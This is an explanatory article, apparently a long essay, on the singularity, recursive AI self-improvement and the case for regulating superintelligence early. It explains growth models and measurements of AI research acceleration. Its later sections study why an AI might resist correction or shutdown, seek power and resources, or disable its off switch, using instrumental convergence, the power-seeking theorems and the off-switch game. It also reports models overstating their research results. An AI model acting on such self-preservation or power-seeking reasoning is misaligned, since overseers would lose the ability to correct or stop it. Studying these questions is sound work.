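# Uncontrollable superintelligence and the case for governing AI before it arises

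## What is the singularity scenario, and what does the argument for early rules claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine progress becomes too fast, or goes too far beyond human understanding, for people to predict or steer it. In the best-known version, researchers build an AI system that is better than they are at designing AI systems. That system designs a better one, which designs another, and human ability soon matters little. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1950s, mostly as speculation. More recently, some researchers, legal scholars and lawmakers have concluded from this possibility that governments should bind the developers of such systems by law before anyone builds one. Their argument has five steps.

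1. AI can come to exceed humans at nearly everything, perhaps quickly.
2. Nobody can yet guarantee control of such a system.
3. A loss of control would be permanent.
4. Rules that governments make afterwards would come too late.
5. So binding rules must exist beforehand.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises and step 5 is the conclusion, but the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that rules would work. A person can accept all four premises and still think that a law against superintelligence would only give the lead to whoever ignores it. The "perhaps quickly" in step 1 also matters. If machines overtook people over several decades, governments might learn from smaller failures and legislate as they went, and step 4 would be much weaker. The argument assumes that there is no second try and that the chance of catastrophe is large enough to worry about, though not that catastrophe is likely.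 The five steps do not specify how large that chance must be.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a skilled human across most intellectual work. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested that a superintelligence should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

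US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a much lower threshold for superintelligence. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill of September 2026, "artificial superintelligence" includes any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches human performance is AGI, so their ban would cover AGI too. An earlier bill in the same Congress, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines the term more narrowly and requires superhuman performance, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

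An intelligence explosion is the accelerating improvement that results when AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Before the term was in use, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". Alignment doesn't require control, since an aligned system might do what people want even if nobody could stop it. Engineers might also keep a badly misaligned system harmless by switching it off in time. Step 2 is most worrying if alignment and control both fail.

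Loss of control, as used here, is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. Official definitions vary a good deal, and a comparison by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found that they differ on whether control can be regained. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by AI scientists, describes systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets the lowest threshold of the three, because it counts a system that behaves contrary to its instructions as a loss of control.

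These differences matter for step 3, because defining loss of control as permanent makes the step true by definition and proves nothing about the world. Stix and colleagues address this by grading events on how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, which in their scheme means human extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because its course is so uncertain, so their scale doesn't cover a world in which people live on but no longer decide anything. Many writers who worry about superintelligence have that world in mind as well as extinction.

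### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" causes much confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished three uses of it in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and each has a modest form and a strong one.

In the "accelerating change" sense, technology speeds up its own progress, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago and will keep getting faster. The strong form adds that this progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. In the "event horizon" sense, minds smarter than ours will produce a future stranger than anything people can picture, and in the strong form that future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky explained that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. In the "intelligence explosion" sense, smarter minds are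 better at making minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop. The strong form borrows from nuclear physics. If each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process grows until it meets physical limits. If the average is just below one, the process dies out. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to a chain of about ten in total.

Although the modest claims support one another, the strong ones are contradictory. Anyone who extends a curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable after all, and that research will keep its old pace once machines have taken it over.

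Chalmers noted a fourth, mathematical sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose a machine needs two years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and every successor does the same. The generations then take 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years, so infinitely many fit into four years. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers said, but it still allows intelligence far above the human level.

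The feedback loop matters most to the five steps because it is the reason to expect step 1 to happen quickly. Unpredictability lends some support to step 2. Smooth acceleration by itself does little to support the case and may even weaken it, because legislators could see the threshold coming if progress really followed a curve.

### From Good to Bostrom

Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. In the same decade, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, as his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later recalled. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress.

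The mechanism comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good also responded to people who saw no point in building an artificial human when having children is easier. He argued that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only about twice as much.

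Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because the safeguard depends on the good behaviour of the machine it should guard against. Good did not pursue what happens if the machine is not docile, and later readers have sometimes left the condition out. Chalmers, for example, quotes the passage but stops just before it.

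Good did not call for restraint either. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good valued such a machine at a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, but granted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning its value could be negative. Good also thought the machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century, which was wrong. The guess that it would use a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement, has proved much more accurate.

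In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) addressed what Good had not, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He described the change as a runaway "beyond any hope of control", with physical extinction as one possible result. He did not think that locking the machine up would work. Nor did he think that rules built into its mind would, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The paper contains steps 1 and 2 in roughly their present form, and much of the worry behind step 3.

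Yet Vinge, who wrote one of the founding texts of the scenario, flatly denied in it that rules could stop the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and feared it. Vinge based this on competition alone and offered no evidence about treaties or past prohibitions, but anybody who defends step 5 has to answer the point. He did allow that the singularity might never happen, for instance if hardware progress levelled off, and he gave a window that is still open: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

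The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public and changed its character. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, described a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributed this change to a "law of accelerating returns". He claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expected people to merge with their machines until no distinction between the two remained, which makes it hard to say what losing control to the machines would mean. His account adds very little support for early rules.

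Chalmers brought discipline. The 2010 paper breaks the scenario into premises, so that a critic has to say which one fails:

- there will be AI of at least human level;
- if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human;
- if so, there will soon be superintelligence.

"Soon" here means within decades, and each premise holds only "absent defeaters", an important qualification. The last premise rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This may be false. If a 10 percent gain in one generation yields only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21 percent and there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still found the thesis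 plausible. He noted that a modest difference in ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can greatly change what gets designed.

Another objection is that intelligence may not be one measurable thing. Chalmers replied that the argument works as long as some capacity, such as programming, helps to produce systems with more of that capacity, and abilities people care about rise along with it.

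A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers listed disasters, a lack of desire to continue, and active prevention "by legal, financial, and military means". Law is therefore one of the things that could make the forecast false. Chalmers thought defeaters of will and policy were the most likely kind, but doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that their government would not try prevention because a foreign power might then get there first, which was also Vinge's objection.

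In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" because it had gathered too many meanings, and focused on what follows an intelligence explosion more than on the explosion itself. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans have the advantage of building the machine, but Bostrom thought they would probably get only one chance: "Once unfriendly superintelligence exists, it would prevent us from replacing it". A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, which supports acting before one exists. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom said that if we "had our act together globally", the sensible course would be to postpone superintelligence until people know how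 to build it safely. According to a review in the magazine Reason, Bostrom also proposed a worldwide research collaboration to keep any one nation or group from rushing ahead. Bostrom wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

### From philosophy to legislation

Bostrom made no claim in 2014 that a breakthrough was near, and Chalmers had said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would be surprising. Legislators could leave such matters to philosophers then, but that is much harder by December 2026. The strongest public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems also do a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research, and Good's argument depends on machines doing this kind of work.

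None of this amounts to superintelligence in Chalmers's sense. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that the evidence was too thin to tell when or how they might. Supporters of early rules see this uncertainty as a reason not to wait. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders and Casar presented their bill on September 3 as a way to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control".

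## Could AI that does AI research set off runaway improvement?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to take over the design of machines. At an AI company, researchers typically think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code, and test the change on a small model. They keep the change if it helps. The company then trains its next large model with all the changes it kept, which makes the model more capable for the same amount of computing. If the new model can also propose changes, write code and run experiments, the next round takes less time and produces a model that is even better at research. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

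The loop won't necessarily speed up. Each round improves the AI doing the research but also uses up the easiest ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Economists have a growth model of these opposing effects that gives an exact condition for runaway improvement.

### A growth model

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing, and let R be research effort. Then

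growth rate of S ∝ R^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. The real value is probably lower, because people working in parallel duplicate work and wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) sets how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.7, a staff of fixed size needs about 1.6 times as long for each doubling of S as for the one before, whatever the value of λ. Companies have so far made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips.

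Now suppose AI does all the research. When S doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

and progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Here is what happens in three cases, with the time that the first doubling takes as the unit:

| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
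|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | takes 0.81 times as long | 4.7 |
| 0 | takes just as long | 10 |
| −0.3 | takes 1.23 times as long | 30 |

If the first doubling takes a year, then at 0.3 the second takes 0.81 years, the third 0.66, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take only about 5.3 years in total, at which point S becomes infinite. At −0.3, S still grows a thousandfold in thirty years, but its growth keeps slowing, and the tenth doubling takes more than six times as long as the first.

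Software can't become infinitely good, because learning a task must take some minimum amount of computing, and S stops growing once software reaches that minimum. This ceiling affects the size of an explosion much more than its date, because later doublings are so quick. At 0.3, the first ten doublings take 4.7 units of time and the next ten take only 0.6. Long before software reaches the ceiling, the time that experiments take would probably limit the doublings. If the first doubling takes five months, the twentieth should take about three days, but companies need weeks or months to train a large model. Unless they can add improvements to a model they have already trained, the doublings can't keep speeding up at this rate.

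Replacing R with S also assumes that research depends only on thinking. Research takes experiments too, and better software doesn't create more chips to run them on. If labour and experiments matter equally and the stock of chips is fixed, R rises only with the square root of S. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, the exponent then falls from 0.3, which gives a runaway, to −0.2, which gives a slowdown in which each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

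### How large are the exponents?

AI software already improves very fast, even though people still do much of the work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles roughly every 4.6 months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

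How the pace would change once AI took over AI research is much less certain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, models what happens after a company has automated all of its AI research. In the model, the outcome depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its limits. The returns are measured by r, the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. In the notation above, r is λ divided by β, so a runaway needs r above 1. The paper's central estimate is 1.2, but its range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a runaway and a slowdown.

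Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, had earlier estimated the same number from the histories of particular kinds of software. Their estimates were about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. These are narrow fields, and no one knows how well they represent work on large language models.

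With an r of 1.2, progress accelerates gradually. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 94 percent as long as the one before, and the blow-up comes after about 18 times the length of the first doubling. At today's pace, that is nearly seven years. But if automation also makes research ten times faster at the start, the first doubling takes two weeks and the whole process about eight months. This is why the initial speed-up matters so much in Davidson and Houlden's model. Even if λ were slightly below β, a society could experience something very like an explosion, because a large initial speed-up would compress several years of progress into one before the slowdown became noticeable.

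The size of that jump depends on how much of the work AI can't yet do. If AI did 80 percent of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times faster. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* tries to identify the remaining work. Named after a US government database of occupations, it divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are judgments, and Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt, but repeating the exercise would show whether the share of work that AI can't do is shrinking.

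### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad criticized Chalmers's proportionality thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that growth rarely keeps accelerating for a long time, so anyone who predicts that it will needs strong evidence. He also argued that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is weak evidence that design ability would keep pace with intelligence over many generations of machines. That seems right, and it leaves the thesis without much support, though it doesn't show that Chalmers was wrong.

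Thorstad also gave reasons to expect slow growth, and the best known is that good ideas become harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But over roughly the same four decades, density doubled about every two years, while the number of researchers doubled only about every ten. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers, which gives an r of about 5. If chips had been able to do chip research in proportion to their density, the growth model would have predicted a violent runaway. So ideas can get much harder to find without ruling out an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the researchers multiply, and for AI software that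 ratio seems far less favourable to an explosion than it was for chips.

The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows, and Thorstad expected some parts of AI development to resist acceleration. The model with a fixed stock of chips shows how this could happen, and even that model favors an explosion, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, research speed levels off at a limit set by the chips. Defenders of the explosion hypothesis reply that cleverer researchers choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and waste fewer chips. This is plausible, but how much it would help is an empirical question. Thorstad also pointed out that growth must end at physical limits, such as those set by energy and the size of atoms, but this tells us very little about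 whether it stops near the human level.

Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power rose exponentially for decades, while performance in chess, Go and weather prediction rose roughly in a straight line. But whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points between two players multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker's by ten. A steady rise in Elo against a fixed opponent is therefore exponential growth in that ratio. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. The growth model avoids this problem by measuring software by how much computing it saves, but someone still has to estimate how much computing separates a good researcher from a superhuman one.

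Together, the objections give good reason to doubt the early view that an explosion was nearly automatic, but much less reason to think it won't happen. Thorstad also wrote before AI did any sizeable share of AI research and before the current measurements were available.

### Measurements inside the companies

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a randomised trial from early 2025 in which software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI tools, but believed they were working faster. The models of that time were far weaker than today's. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) traces METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022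 to about 12 hours in early 2026, which is more than ten doublings. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to prefer outside measurements to surveys.

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

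METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The index covers well-specified tasks, and its benchmarks are becoming too easy for the best models. In METR's wider review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research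 are also getting harder to measure.

A more awkward weakness is that the public has to trust METR's judgment on the central question of how much AI contributes. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. There is no particular reason to distrust METR, which took no payment and was open about a team member who had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check its result.

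Not all researchers expected this acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who looks only at released models can still read the data as one jump with no lasting change of pace, but the acceleration is clear when internal models are included.

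A doubling of progress also implies that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation goes like this:

1. Capability grows through better software and through more computing. If computing keeps its old pace and software normally supplies half to two thirds of the growth, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
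2. Better software comes from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary speed-up has risen to perhaps ten times.

Cotra pictured each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close, though self-reports of this kind misled the developers in 2025. On a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration feeds on itself, superintelligence arrives within a year.

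The same arithmetic partly supports Thorstad, because it means that a tenfold speed-up of labour only doubles the speed of progress. The limits on acceleration are real and strong, but METR's data can't settle whether they are strong enough to prevent runaway improvement. Progress at twice the old pace fits a one-off boost from automation that will fade as ideas get harder to find equally well as it fits the start of continuing acceleration. METR compared two periods, and it would take at least a third to tell those possibilities apart. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the boost being temporary, but Anthropic redacted the details here too.

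Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models.

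OpenAI has instead measured how much work its agents finish alone. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October the agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest spending at $23,000.

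The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they thought an agent could manage, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI now does. As agents improve, people will also give them harder tasks, which pushes the figure down, so a doubling in seven months is impressive. The 25 percent is still more useful for anyone worried about bottlenecks, because people have to do the tasks where agents fail.

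### Can AI have the ideas?

Most of these numbers concern tasks with a clear right answer. An AI system that fully replaced researchers would also have to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when a result is weaker than it looks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the usual benchmarks don't measure these abilities, because they reward progress on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

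In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, so no model could have seen the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have judged answers that differed from their own too harshly. Even so, the gap between the agents' engineering and their research is striking.

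Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reached a similar result using a more reliable measure. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method and compared their results with a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated their results, a serious fault when later research builds on those findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

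The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows signs of the same pattern. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* likens deep improvements to fruit on high branches and shallow ones to fruit on low branches. Muon, a training method from original human research in the contest, cut the training time by 21 percent in a single step. AI systems helped with four of the more recent improvements, which the essay describes as shallower. AI can still be very good at finding shallow improvements. On a separate task, an AI method beat the best human versions of a piece of chip-level code by more than 15 percent.

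These tests don't contradict the acceleration at Anthropic. METR reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers at the company described "signs of life". For now, people still come up with the ideas and AI speeds up their work, so the growth model's assumption that AI does all the research is false, though it may not stay false for long. The models in both tests are a generation old, and the companies run stronger ones internally with far more computing than an outside group can afford. In mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, AI has gone from competition problems to famous open ones within about a year. AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and philosophy in how easily results can be checked. Researchers can try and score many ideas, and only the choice of direction is hard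 to check.

### How soon?

Forecasts have changed a lot in three years. Almost 3,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave, in aggregate, a 50 percent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. By November 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd was extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models would lead its research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year, as Mowshowitz reported. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a company's goal is weak evidence because ambitious targets also attract investors and staff.

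Google DeepMind, by its own account, is less far along. In the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, it lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated about a 31 percent chance that DeepMind will report crossing such a threshold before the end of 2027.

In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. His argument depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics, and the best evidence against it is the failed attempts to invent a training method.

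Ege Erdil, who helped to estimate the returns to research at Epoch AI, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation, but also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. The two forecasters' likely dates are more than a decade apart, but the case for early rules depends only on a serious chance that the date is soon. Erdil is the more sceptical of the two, and even a 20 percent chance in a little over two years is already quite high.

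## Why might a superintelligence be impossible to control?

Runaway improvement would be much less worrying if people could always correct or switch off the system it produced. Writers who doubt this make three different claims, and often slide from one to another:

- Control is unproven. Nobody has shown that any known method would work on a superintelligence.
- Control is very hard. Most attempts would fail, because capable systems tend to resist correction.
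- Control is impossible. No method could work, however long people looked for one.

These claims lead to different laws. If control is only unproven, a government could let developers go ahead once they had shown that their methods of control work. If control is very hard, showing this may take decades, so the same law would amount to a long halt. If control is impossible, a ban should be permanent.

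Step 2 of the argument for early rules is that nobody can yet guarantee control. Even critics largely accept that control is unproven. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the main arguments for catastrophe but grants that current systems are hard to interpret and that some bad goals may escape detection. On its own, the lack of a guarantee is a weak argument for stricter rules. Nobody can prove a new drug safe before the first person takes it, so companies try it on a few volunteers. Superintelligence needs stricter treatment only if there is some positive reason to expect control to fail, or if nobody could undo a failure.

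### Any goal, similar means

The usual argument that control would fail starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

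Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine clever enough to outwit people would not necessarily be wise enough to treat them well. It might understand human morality perfectly and not care about it. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Gallow points out that a machine trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things it could want.

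The second idea is instrumental convergence. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would adopt some of the same subgoals. Bostrom later listed similar ones: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even a machine without a survival instinct would have a reason to avoid being turned off.

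Together, the two ideas explain how a machine could be dangerous without malice. Bostrom imagined one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would produce more digits, so it has a reason to acquire everything it can. People are an obstacle to that goal because they might switch it off, and because they use land and energy that could go to computers. If it let its makers change its goal, it would calculate fewer digits, so it also has a reason to resist the change.

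### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. In their model, a machine moves between a finite number of states of the world. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. They define the power of a state as

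POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total reward the best policy earns from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the machine is already there and can't change it. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front turns the total into something like an average per step. E means the average over the reward functions the machine might have. Power is therefore how well a machine can be expected to do from a given position before anyone knows its reward function.

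Suppose every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. A machine that is off stays off and gets that state's reward, so its power is ½. In a room with two spots, a machine that can stay in whichever has the higher reward has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. A far-sighted machine that can stay in one spot but can visit the other only every second step has a power of about 0.58.

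The theorems hold even if the rewards aren't random. Any reward function's numbers can be shuffled among the states in every possible way. If one action keeps open a copy of all the options that another does, and perhaps more, then at least half of the shuffles that favour one of the two actions favour the first. (The exact theorems add conditions on how the states connect.) For example, if a far-sighted machine can end up in any of 100 lasting states, all with different rewards, and one of them is "off", then "off" is the best ending in only one shuffle out of 100. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game, while survival leaves thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

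These results rest on strong assumptions. The machine must follow an optimal policy, which no trained system does, and it must see the whole state of a finite world. The options must also match closely enough for one set to contain a copy of the other. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the assumption of optimality and showed that similar tendencies hold for many imperfect decision-makers, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

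A bigger difficulty is that the theorems count every shuffle equally, while developers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, though they thought it might still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. They also wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking, as they define it, takes power from others. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the tendency to stay switched on extends to hoarding resources at other people's expense.

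The theorems suggest that a machine's tendency to seek more options depends on how far ahead it plans. A machine built to maximize only its next reward has no general reason to prefer a situation with more options, because those options would affect only later rewards. Companies are training their systems to carry out longer and longer tasks, which moves them towards the kind of machine in which the tendency is strongest.

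### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked what kind of machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

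Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks first and the human knows which case holds, the human will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot should leave the switch working and wait for the human's decision.

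The robot benefits from waiting for the human's decision because, if the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was bad and is better off stopping. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing and would have no reason to wait.

If a robot is certain that an action is worth +10, it gains nothing by first asking a human who is sure to allow it, because it gets 10 either way. If there is even a slight chance that the human will wrongly switch it off, asking is worth less than 10 and the robot has a reason to disable the switch. Uncertainty about human wishes also does not restrain a robot that only wants paperclips, because the human's decision gives it no information about what it cares about.

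Human error also weakens the incentive for an uncertain robot. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision equally often for good and bad actions. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, the robot should stop asking once errors pass a certain rate:

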